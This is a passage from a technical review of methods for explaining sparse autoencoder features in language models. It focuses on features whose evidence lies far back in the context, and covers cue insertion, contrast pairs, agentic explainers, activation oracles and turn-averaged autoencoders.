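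Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrase as one of the main tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, another version of the study of "reasoning" features described earlier. They had Gemini 3 Pro reword the passages that activated a feature most strongly, while keeping the reasoning intact. A paraphrase counted against the feature if the feature's activation fell below 5% of its highest original value. Because the procedure could search for new paraphrases for up to ten rounds, a success shows only that some rewording suppresses the feature, not that most do. Writing 20 paraphrases in advance and reporting how many suppress the feature would give a better estimate of how far it depends on wording.

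A researcher can also leave the text alone and block the tested token from attending to the introduction. This avoids awkward wording, but the token may still get the information through tokens in between that attended to the introduction, whereas replacing the text removes the information entirely.

### Putting cue words into unrelated text

The tests described so far remove context that a feature seems to need. Cue insertion is an attempt to make the feature fire without that context, and is most useful when the proposed label is abstract, like reasoning or deception.

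Ma and colleagues applied it on a large scale. In each setting, they chose the 100 features whose activations differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They found the words, pairs and triples that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of these into 64-token chunks of web text. Some versions put them at the start, some scattered them, and some included the words that usually come before them. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations with and without the insertion, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

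The earlier range of 45% to 90% counts every feature with $d$ of at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect. With a threshold of 0.8, conventionally a large effect, the range is 23% to 66% across the 14 settings in the main results. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest result across all the insertion methods, which makes an effect easier to find. Even so, that many features responding strongly to a few inserted words counts against the claim that they represent reasoning.

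Ma and colleagues called the remaining features context-dependent and examined 248 of them. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. They concluded that none was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", which are short enough to fit in a 32-token excerpt. The studied model's inputs never exceeded 64 tokens, so "context-dependent" here refers only to short-range context, and the study can't rule out features that depend on a problem statement several hundred tokens earlier.

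Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. They model an activation as $h = a v_1 + b g$. The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that recurs in reasoning, such as "wait". The random vector $g$ has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over $m$ other directions, which represent all the ways in which one piece of reasoning can differ from another. If the SAE's penalty on activity is $\lambda$, the share of the second part that it recovers, measured by squared length, is on average at most

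$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda/b = 0.5$, this limit is 48% if the variation covers 16 directions and 1.4% if it covers 100. The penalty removes many small components more readily than one large one, so the cue remains and the rest mostly disappears. The model is highly simplified, since it treats the variation in reasoning as random noise and covers only the SAE's choice of activations, with the directions already correct. But it gives a reason to suspect a nearby cue whenever a single feature appears to represent something broad and varied.

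Ronge and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale, with chosen examples. One feature in layer 29 of Llama is automatically labeled as references to coffee, but it fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". That one unrelated word was enough to refute the label. When they suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

Ronge and colleagues also compared coffee-related features on single words and short phrases. A feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, didn't fire on "coffee" alone but fired after "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison. Another fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A third fired on coffee words whatever surrounded them. The labels didn't reflect these differences. The researchers didn't test longer passages, so even the third feature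 might behave differently in a long document.

The choice of cue words matters too, and a feature's top excerpts, which Ma and colleagues used, may not contain the right ones. Liu and colleagues scanned the model's whole vocabulary and found 22 tokens that activated a certain feature on their own. None of them appeared in the feature's 45 examples on Neuronpedia, most of which showed it firing on "the". For another feature, they placed candidate tokens in six short templates, and the strongest was "endforeach", a programming keyword also missing from the public examples. A scan like this takes little extra effort and can prevent the mistaken conclusion that no single word is enough to activate a feature.

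Cue insertion can also confirm that distant evidence is sufficient. Putting "Okafor" alone into a recipe shouldn't make the Okafor feature fire. Adding "Dr Amina Okafor" near the start and the surname near the end should. If the feature also fires when the two mentions are only 25 tokens apart, it needs an introduction but not a distant one, so its label shouldn't mention distance.

### Related tests on image features

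Researchers who study image models have the same problem. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Attention mixes information between patches, so a feature can fire on a patch in one corner of the image because of something in another corner.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose CaFE, a method that traces a feature's activation back to the image patches that caused it. They used it on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. One feature, labelled "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor. CaFE traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only if there was also a frowning face. The active patch alone would not have been enough to describe the feature correctly.

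To check the attributions, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and restored patches in order of their estimated importance. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they restored the patches on which it fired most strongly. A similar test would work for text. One could place the active token after a long unrelated passage, restore the original words in order of attribution, and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the full activation. Those words could give an explainer much shorter evidence than the whole document.

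Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer and judged by eye whether each fired in a different place from its cause. They found few such features before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22, but the judgements were subjective and the percentage may not hold for language models.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They cut two overlapping crops from an image, with one shifted by a single patch in each direction, and compared where a feature fired within the shared area. For feature $j$, with activation maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ scaled to sum to one, the score is

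$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{D}\,\mathrm{mean}\big[\mathrm{EMD}(M_1, M_2)\big],$$

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared area. The mean is over the five images that activate the feature most strongly. A feature for fur should stay on the fur and score near zero. In three versions of CLIP, between 15% and 32% of features scored above a threshold that Ro and colleagues chose separately for each model from the distribution of scores.

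The score measures how far a feature's activation moves, but they interpret a high score as a sign that the feature uses information from the whole image. A feature whose activation stayed in one place would score low even if it used the whole image. The high-scoring features also fire mainly on patches with abnormally large activations, the image equivalent of the tokens that Delisle and Tan warn about. In the smallest model, these features' average activation was 83 on those patches and under 2 elsewhere.

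Shifting the crop also changes the position of every patch and the content at the edges. The score can't separate these two effects, but they are easy to separate in text. Adding 50 unrelated tokens to the start of a document moves every later token and keeps all the evidence. Replacing 50 early tokens with 50 others removes evidence while the remaining tokens stay in place. Running both versions on the same examples would show which change the feature responds to.

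## Writing explanations that cover distant evidence

If replacing earlier text switches a feature off, a good description has to mention that text. A pipeline can keep the same SAE and show the explainer better excerpts or let it run experiments. It can also describe the feature without excerpts, using its effects, its weights or the activation itself. Methods that don't use excerpts avoid the problem of a short window, but most of them describe what the feature does without explaining why it fired.

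### Longer excerpts

A better explainer doesn't seem to help much when the excerpts are short. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and people. The median fuzzing scores were 0.76, 0.75 and 0.75, and the median detection scores were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.74, although people explained only 100 features. When Llama reasoned in steps, the scores were 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.73 for detection. Perhaps all the explainers lacked the same evidence. But the scorer's excerpts were also short, so better labels for long-range features might not have scored higher.

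The simplest remedy is to use ten excerpts of 128 tokens instead of 40 excerpts of 32, as suggested earlier. Paulo and colleagues tested the length and number of excerpts separately, and tested lengths only up to 64 tokens, so this combination is an extrapolation from their results.

To cover more distant evidence, a pipeline could use the shortening test to set the length of each excerpt, including just enough text to restore 90% of the activation. Suppose 28 of a feature's 40 examples need 32 tokens and the other 12 need 600. The explainer would read 8,096 tokens, about a fifth of what 40 excerpts of 1,024 tokens would require. At the prices estimated earlier, that would cost about $1,300 to $2,800 per million features. The studied model would also process about 27,000 extra tokens per feature to run the shortening test at four lengths. An obvious weakness of this proposal is that the explainer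 would have to find the one useful sentence among perhaps 30 in each 600-token excerpt.

Explainers may well miss that sentence. Liu and Deng, citing earlier work by EleutherAI, report that more context can make explanations vaguer. Made-up features would allow a test of the explainer without an SAE, because the explainer's only input is marked text. Someone could mark tokens in real documents according to a known rule, such as "surnames of people the text introduced at least 300 tokens earlier", and give them invented activations. Measuring how often the explainer's descriptions recover the rule at several distances would show how far back it can be trusted.

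It would also help if the explainer quoted the earlier words it relied on. The pipeline could then replace those words and check whether the activation falls.

### Excerpts chosen by attribution

If attribution has already suggested which earlier words matter, the pipeline can leave out most of the text between those words and the point where the feature activates. For the Okafor feature, the excerpt might be the sentence that introduces Dr Amina Okafor, a note that 480 tokens are missing, and "Okafor declined to comment". Without the note, the explainer might assume that the two sentences are adjacent.

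This design is also a proposal, so its costs are estimates. If each excerpt keeps the usual 32 tokens and adds the two 24-token spans with the highest attribution, 40 excerpts come to 3,200 tokens. That is two and a half times the current number and would cost about $500 to $1,100 per million features.

Finding the right spans can take much more compute than reading them. For an SAE trained on attention outputs, one run of the model per example is enough. For an SAE trained on the residual stream, the pipeline should also check the attribution by replacing text. Dividing the preceding 1,000 tokens into 16 spans and replacing each in turn would take 16 runs per example, or about 655,000 tokens for a feature with 40 examples. That is feasible for 100 features, which would take 66 million tokens, but a million features would take 655 billion.

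The method can go wrong in several ways:

- Attribution has the weaknesses described earlier. Extending each span to the whole sentence would help where it credits only a full stop.
- Some features fire because something is absent, such as an earlier mention of a name. There is no span to show.
- Every feature has two highest-scoring spans, even one that fires on "the" wherever it appears. The explainer would probably treat these spans as meaningful.

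The last problem is the most serious because it would lead to false long-range descriptions of ordinary features. The pipeline should therefore add a span only if replacing it substantially lowers the feature's activation.

### Pairs that differ only in the distant text

A contrast pair is two versions of a document that differ only in the distant span. The feature fires in one version but not in the other. For example, the first version might introduce Dr Amina Okafor and the second Dr Helen Marsh, while both contain the same later sentence about Okafor. The explainer sees both versions with their activations, say 8.0 and 0.5, and describes what in the distant span changes the activation.

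This removes most coincidences. Both versions are news reports in the same tone with the same words near the surname, so genre, tone and nearby words cannot explain why the activation fell. Ten pairs with 80 tokens per version would take 1,600 tokens of the explainer's input, up from the current 1,280. The pipeline also needs a language model to write the replacements and a run of the studied model to check each one. If one replacement in four is natural and switches the feature off, ten pairs will take about 40 runs.

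A contrast pair shows that something in the changed span matters, but several words in the span could be responsible. Replacing "Dr Amina Okafor" changes the first name and the surname at once, so further pairs should change one word at a time. Finding a contrast pair also depends on knowing which text to change. If the text contains two introductions and the pipeline changes only one, it may find no pair.

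The pairs would also make a good scoring test if the explainer hasn't already seen them. A scorer using a label like "surnames in news reports" would give the same answer for both versions and be right exactly half the time, while a scorer using a correct label can reach 100% if it sees the distant span. Contrast pairs are also a proposal, but I expect them to be the most informative of the three kinds of excerpt for features with a single distant cause.

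### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer can also gather its own evidence. Liu and colleagues built an agent called DAFI, short for Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation, that writes three hypotheses about each feature. One describes what activates it, one describes what the model becomes more likely to output when the feature is strengthened, and one describes how the two are related. The agent works as follows:

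1. It collects activating examples, either from Neuronpedia or by putting every token in the vocabulary into a short template.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes the hypotheses.
3. The agent tests them. For the input hypothesis, it uses the intended examples and near misses described earlier. For the output hypothesis, it strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely.
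4. If a hypothesis fails, the agent makes the smallest change that might repair it and repeats only the steps affected. It stops after ten rounds at most and keeps the best set of hypotheses.

If $A$ is the share of intended examples that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't, the input score is

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

This score is low if either share is low, so a label can't score well by being very broad or very narrow. The output score measures how much of the increase in token scores the hypothesis covers, minus a penalty for including tokens that the feature suppresses. A language model rates the relation between input and output from 1 to 5.

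The share of 250 Gemma 2 2B features that passed all three tests rose from 8% to 80%, after about three rounds on average. On 100 features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only the input side. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0% on 25 features but used 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with 0.76 million for DAFI. Some of DAFI's improvement probably comes from selection, because it keeps the round that does best on the same scores that Liu and colleagues report.

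DAFI also stores successful repairs as reusable instructions. As it worked through 120 features, its joint pass rate on 50 other features rose from 58% to 92%, with most of the gain coming in the first 20. It would cost about 8 cents per feature at $0.10 per million tokens, or about $2.30 at $3 per million. These costs are reasonable for a few hundred important features but high for a million.

DAFI's evidence comes from short text. Its first vocabulary scan uses sequences of two tokens, a start marker and the candidate token. Only five of the 100 features in the probing experiment led to further scans, and the sequences in those scans averaged about four tokens. The Neuronpedia examples come from 128-token prompts. Starting from the two-token scan, DAFI still reached an input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia. This could mean most of these features have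 local causes, but the prompts that test the hypotheses may also be too short to reveal distant ones.

The agent's standard repair could even make a long-range label worse. If prompts based on "surnames of people in the news" fail to activate the Okafor feature, DAFI records low coverage. The standard repair is then to narrow the hypothesis to the observed token pattern and write new prompts. This would push the label towards particular surnames, even though the missing condition is an introduction hundreds of tokens earlier.

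Longer templates are feasible. When a scan varies only the last token, the model can process a fixed 500-token opening once and reuse the result for every candidate. Varying a word at the start of the opening takes more compute, because the model has to recompute everything after it. Trying the whole vocabulary there would require processing 128 million token positions, about 27 times as many as the corpus pass behind the Neuronpedia examples. Fifty well-chosen replacements would require only 25,000. An agent that could delete, pad and replace early text could therefore recover a distant cause, but it would need some long documents on which the feature fires to guide its edits.

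### Describing what the feature makes the model say

Output-centric descriptions don't need the missing text because they describe the feature's effect. The usual method is to strengthen the feature and list the tokens that become more likely. Token Change, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is one such method. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it had an output score of 27.8%, compared with 66.7% for DAFI's repeated revisions.

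Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures how well a description $z$ fits the effect. For prompts $x$, let $G(x)$ be the model's ordinary continuations and $G_I(x)$ its continuations while the feature is artificially strengthened. Then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim G_I(x)} \log p(z \mid y') - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim G(x)} \log p(z \mid y)\Big],$$

where $p(z \mid y)$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the description after reading the text $y$. If the description has a probability of 0.001 after ordinary text and 0.004 after altered text, that pair contributes $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A description that fits both equally well contributes nothing.

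For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used ten prompts to write the description and 30 others to score it, with continuations of up to eight tokens. They also matched the strength of the interventions, measured by the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities (the KL divergence). Without this control, a very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to describe but uninformative. Trained SAE features scored higher than features from a random SAE. Scores were low in early layers and generally higher in later layers, so the method is less useful for early features.

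Paulo and colleagues chose prompts on which the feature fired, but the same intervention works on any prompt, so researchers can describe the feature's effect even if they haven't found the distant cause.

What a feature promotes is usually a poor guide to what activates it, though. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 features with good descriptions of both, and found the same concept in only 29%. Another 64% had different but related concepts. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. They found no connection in the remaining 7%, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

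Induction features are a useful exception. The "board" feature promotes the word that followed "black" earlier in the text, so its effect identifies the distant word to look for. A pipeline could search the preceding text for the tokens a feature promotes, replace any it finds, and check whether the feature still fires. This should also work for features that promote a particular name. It wouldn't work for the Okafor feature if strengthening it mainly produces verbs like "said".

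### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng describe features without running any text through the model. They compare a feature's encoder direction with every token's embedding, which suggests what activates the feature. They also compare its decoder direction with the model's output vectors, which suggests what the feature promotes. Their other two comparisons, described earlier, estimate how the feature affects attention in the next layer.

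In Llama 3.1 8B, the input comparison finds many features with a coherent group of tokens in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. With the output comparison, the share of such features rises from near zero to over half in the last layer. Liu and Deng checked the output predictions by removing features from real runs. Removing a feature changed the score of its predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for control features of similar size.

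They tested the attention predictions the same way. Some features strongly direct the next layer's attention towards a few others, and removing them typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. This is good evidence about the features' effects, including those that no list of excerpts would reveal.

The input comparison reveals little about distant causes because it covers only the token at the feature's own position, while the evidence for a long-range feature arrives through attention. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their method misses "long-range specialists", but they measure range in layers and mean features that influence layers beyond the next one. Such a feature can still depend on the current word alone.

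The same arithmetic could run in the other direction. Let $e_i$ be the feature's encoder direction, $u_t$ the embedding of token $t$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ the matrices that an earlier attention head uses to copy information. The product

$$e_i \cdot W_O W_V u_t$$

estimates how much the feature would rise if that head attended to token $t$. Ranking the vocabulary by this number would produce a list of possible distant cues to insert into text. It is only a rough proposal, because it ignores the MLPs and treats the earlier position as if it held nothing but its own token.

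### Models that read activations

The remaining approach is to give the activation itself to a language model and have it describe what the activation contains. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, do this without training the model for the task. They insert an activation into a model while it processes another prompt, such as a question about a placeholder word. Paulo and colleagues mention a version for SAE features, in which the studied model describes its own feature.

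Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this. An activation oracle is a copy of the studied model, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

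Training used about a million examples and took only ten hours of GPU time for an eight-billion-parameter model. The oracle learned to answer questions about system prompts, to classify text, and to predict the tokens before or after a stretch of activations.

Oracles can report facts that the text doesn't state. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave an oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle named attributes such as the person's favourite food correctly about 14% of the time with open models, up from about 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time with Claude Haiku 3.5. But these facts came from the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that an oracle can recover information from 500 tokens earlier.

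In the prediction training task, the oracle had to recover at most 20 tokens on either side, so the task didn't reward it for recovering anything distant. The training questions about system prompts are more relevant, because some supplied activations only from the later conversation, and the oracle had to infer an instruction that those tokens didn't contain. To explain a long-range feature, an explainer would need to reconstruct the distant introduction, although critics of such methods worry that they merely reconstruct the input text.

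Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess incorrectly and answer even when their confidence is low. One precaution is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines whether the level of agreement can be read as a probability. A missing answer is also ambiguous, because the activation may lack the information or the oracle may be unable to put it into words, a distinction made in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

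A newer oracle, in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), reads activations from every layer across up to 2,048 tokens, enough to cover both mentions of Okafor. But it could then take the answer from the activations where Okafor is introduced, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the later surname carried the information. To test that, the oracle should receive only the activation at the later surname.

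*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

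These descriptions can express properties of a whole passage. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English. Qwen3-8B received either an essay or descriptions of four to eight activations chosen at random from the essay. With almost all of the 32 prompt wordings, it identified this and other hidden attributes more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. The result is encouraging because the evidence for a writer's native language is probably spread across the essay, but the test doesn't show how far back any of that evidence lay.

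The descriptions may be misleading for two reasons. First, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training starts from summaries, written by Claude, of the text before each activation. This encourages the describing model to mention earlier text, which it may do even when the activation doesn't represent that text. Second, a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier decoder by Chalnev whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear classifiers were better at recognising what the activations represented.

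All these methods also describe more than one feature when they read an ordinary activation. The SAEs in Paulo and colleagues' study had up to about 60 features active on a token, and a description of the activation at "Okafor" could be about any of them. Giving the oracle only the feature's direction would isolate that feature. Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracle to accept such directions, but training it to interpret SAE features gave mixed results, and they left that task out.

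Contrast pairs can also narrow the question. One could take the surname's activation in the version about Dr Okafor, subtract its activation in the version about Dr Marsh, and give the oracle the difference. This is reasonable to try because Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could interpret differences between an original and a fine-tuned model without having been trained on such differences. The difference would contain everything at the surname that depends on the introduction, which may still be more than one feature.

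With a natural language autoencoder, one could instead delete the phrase about an earlier introduction from the description, reconstruct the activation, and run the SAE on the result. If the feature's activation falls, the phrase probably describes information that the feature uses. Testing whether that information came from token 120 still requires changing token 120 and running the model again.

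## Autoencoders that encode a whole turn or passage

With a token-level SAE, the explainer has to work out why a feature fired on one particular token. Some researchers have instead changed the autoencoder so that each feature describes a whole message, passage or step of reasoning, and the explainer can read that entire span. This suits passage-level properties such as tone or correctness, but it's unclear whether it helps with the Okafor feature, which fires on one surname because of an introduction 500 tokens earlier.

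### Averaging over a turn

Der and colleagues work with turns, each of which is one message in a conversation. If a turn $T$ has $|T|$ tokens and $x_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, they compute the average

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

and train an SAE to rebuild it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})) \rVert^2 .$$

The loss has no sparsity penalty because the encoder keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch, with an average of $k = 128$ per turn. The average of a turn's model activations has as many dimensions as a single model activation, so the training code for an ordinary SAE works without changes.

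They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million real conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 features. One pass over the data gave about 1.58 million turn averages, compared with 266 million activations for a token-level SAE, so turns averaged about 168 tokens. The pass took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps what changes slowly along the text and removes what changes from token to token. Roughly, if the activations' projection onto some direction varies randomly and independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over $n$ tokens reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03 in a turn of 1,000 tokens.

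- A topic that adds 0.5 at every token also adds 0.5 to the average. It was half a standard deviation at any one token and is now about 16.
- A signal of 20 at a single token adds only $20/1000 = 0.02$ to the average. It was unmistakable at its own token and is now smaller than the noise.

Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the noise will shrink less than this, but the contrast remains. A feature with evidence at only one token in a turn can vanish from the average. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the activations, so it can't show where in the turn anything happened.

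### Keeping the token detail

Der and colleagues tried two ways to represent both the turn and its tokens. The first, the decoupled model, trains one SAE on the average $\bar{x}$ and another on each token's difference from it, $x_t - \bar{x}$. But removing a turn feature shifts every token by the same amount, so the differences don't change. Turn features therefore can't affect token features, which makes the model unsuitable for tracing causes.

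The second, the nested SAE, is a single autoencoder whose first $h$ features must also rebuild the average on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t)) - x_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \mathrm{dec}_h(\mathrm{enc}_h(\bar{x})) - \bar{x} \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathrm{enc}_h$ and $\mathrm{dec}_h$ use only those $h$ features. In the main version, $h$ is 16,384, half the total, and $\alpha$ is 1, so the two terms have equal weight.

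The table shows each design's squared error as a fraction of the activations' average squared length. An SAE that always returned zeros would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single tokens worse than returning zeros would, so running it token by token is not a sound way to find where a feature comes from. The token-level SAE does badly on averages because its training data included none. Kharlapenko and colleagues had the same problem when they passed averaged task vectors through an ordinary SAE. The nested SAE loses little reconstruction accuracy on either single tokens or averages.

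These errors could hide a distortion caused by the very large activations that Delisle and Tan found on some tokens in Qwen 2.5 7B. Der and colleagues weight every token equally when averaging, so one token with a very large activation could affect the result more than many ordinary tokens. Recomputing the averages without these tokens would show whether the features change.

### Broad descriptions against distinctive details

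To compare the designs, Der and colleagues had Claude label each feature from the 25 examples that activated it most. For turn-averaged features, Claude read the text of each turn with a single activation value. For the others, it read text with the active tokens marked. The researchers then listed the top 128 features for each of 2,000 held-out turns. A token-level SAE produces a separate set of features at every token, so they took each feature's sum or maximum over the turn.

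Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did two kinds of task. In the first, it read one list of labels and picked the matching text out of ten. In the second, it read a structured summary of the turn, with 24 fields such as topic, tone and intended audience, and chose which of two lists of labels described the turn more completely.

| Features | Picked the right text among ten | Average wins on coverage |
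|---|---|---|
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Turn-averaged features came third at picking the right text but first on coverage, while the other four kept the same order on both tasks. A text is easiest to recognise by a rare word, but that word is a poor guide to the text's overall character. Taking the maximum keeps a signal of 20 at full strength whatever the turn's length, while averaging almost erases it in a long turn. The drop from 95.0% to 73.9% should concern anyone looking for a rare trigger.

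The 87.9% win rate needs some discounting because it averages over four alternatives, one of which lost nearly every comparison. Against the token-level maximum, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time. The summaries also favoured broad labels, since their fields describe general characteristics and Claude was instructed not to quote or paraphrase the text.

The result also depends on the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, turn-averaged features won 49.1% of comparisons, no better than chance. Three other set-ups gave between 62.7% and 83.1%. Comparing numerical representations of the labels and the summary fields, which needed no judge, gave scores of 0.663 for turn-averaged features and 0.647 for summed token-level features. Turn-averaged features probably describe a turn's general character more fully, but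 the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The nested SAE's poor results are surprising given its low reconstruction error. About 99% of its top 128 features came from the half trained on averages, so it behaved like a turn-averaged SAE with half the capacity. It found the error in the answer about numbers without a 9, which the token-level SAE missed, but it lost most comparisons on coverage.

Token-level SAEs can also find behaviours that span a whole reply. Der and colleagues had Qwen answer questions under opposite system prompts, such as one that encouraged harm and one that discouraged it, and ranked features by how much more active they were under the first. For the harmful persona, both the token-level and turn-averaged SAEs ranked relevant features highly. For a persona that invents facts, the top turn-averaged feature was about declining to predict uncertain events, which is closer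 to the opposite behaviour. The researchers didn't measure which SAE did better overall. The missing error feature in the number puzzle is therefore weak evidence of how often token-level SAEs fail on such properties.

### Documents of 30,000 tokens

An average has the same size however many tokens go into it, so Der and colleagues also tried their SAEs on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a benchmark for long texts. These documents were roughly 150 times as long as the average training turn, and the researchers treated each one as a single span. They report two examples, chosen by hand from about 50.

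One document is a 26,920-token article about investing in technology shares. The turn-averaged SAE found features for share advice, macroeconomics, index funds and company earnings. The token-level SAE found most of these but not macroeconomics. The other document is a 30,023-token paper about drawing realistic grass in computer graphics. The turn-averaged features covered graphics, video games, programming, deep learning and academic writing, while none of the token-level features listed were about graphics.

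These are encouraging results for an SAE trained on short chat messages, though two chosen cases can't show how reliable it is. The labels also carry over assumptions from the training data. The investment article activated a feature described as "informational financial and investment advice responses", although it isn't a response to anyone. The labels listed for the graphics paper identify its field, but none mentions grass, so a reader wouldn't learn the paper's subject.

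Almost any page of a graphics paper shows its topic, so a long input doesn't necessarily involve a long-range dependence. A signal of 20 at one token of the investment article would add only 0.0007 to the article's average.

### Tracing a reply to earlier turns

An attribution graph maps how features influence each other and the model's output. Each node is an active feature, and each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. With token-level features, the graph soon becomes unreadable. In an example from Der and colleagues, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens has about 128,000 possible nodes across four layers, compared with about 5,000 when there is one node per feature per turn.

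For turn-averaged features, the weight of the edge from feature $A$ to feature $B$ is

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{a_A}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} d_A \cdot g_t .$$

Here $a_A$ is the activation of $A$ in its turn $T_A$, and $d_A$ is $A$'s direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient $g_t$ is the rate at which $B$'s average input changes with the residual stream at token $t$. The sum estimates the effect of $A$ across the whole turn.

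The experiment in this work that comes closest to locating distant evidence uses a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. Der and colleagues asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph, and measured what share of the system prompt's contribution to the output came from that paragraph. For all eight questions, the share was higher than for a neutral request, by between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points.

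Those increases are small. For the question "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the share for the paragraph about showing mathematical working rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, which is less than the 8.3% that an even split would give. The paragraph about the assistant's identity had 20.2% even with the neutral request. Picking the paragraph with the largest share would therefore often give the wrong answer, so the comparison with a neutral request is necessary. The published figures also cover only the intended paragraphs, so another paragraph's share might have risen more.

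Token-level features did about as well on this test, with increases of 0.4 to 1.9 points. The method seems to work because it adds up the contributions by paragraph, which doesn't require a turn-averaged SAE.

The second case study is a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses, then complies, and finally repeats itself. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which Der and colleagues picked out a readable part by hand. This part connects the repetitive output to a feature for attempts to override the model's safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. In the token-level graph, the same search led to features for chemical names and JSON, a data format. This is a plausible account of one conversation, but someone choosing edges by hand can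 favour those that make a good story.

Der and colleagues also tested whether the edges predict what happens when a source feature is changed. They took the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, using 300 held-out conversations and three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. For each edge, they added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction at every token in its turn and measured the change in the target feature's input. The direction of the change matched the edge's sign nearly every time overall, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph.

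The sizes matched less well, especially for turn-averaged features and in longer conversations. Der and colleagues attribute the worse match in longer conversations to effects that a linear estimate leaves out. The test may also explain some of the mismatch. The added vector was always the same length, whereas an edge's weight also depends on how active the source feature was and how long its turn was, so the two numbers could differ even if the linear estimate were perfect.

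Two further checks measured how much of the model's computation the features cover. Completeness is the share of the influence on each node that comes from known features or input tokens rather than reconstruction error. Replacement is the share of paths from input to output that run entirely through features. The nested SAE scored highest on both, and the turn-averaged SAE, which gives the fullest descriptions of a turn, scored lowest.

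None of these checks changes the text, so the researcher still has to replace an earlier turn and rerun the model to confirm that a reply depends on it. The graph can help them choose which of the 14 turns to replace first.

### Encoding chunks of ordinary text

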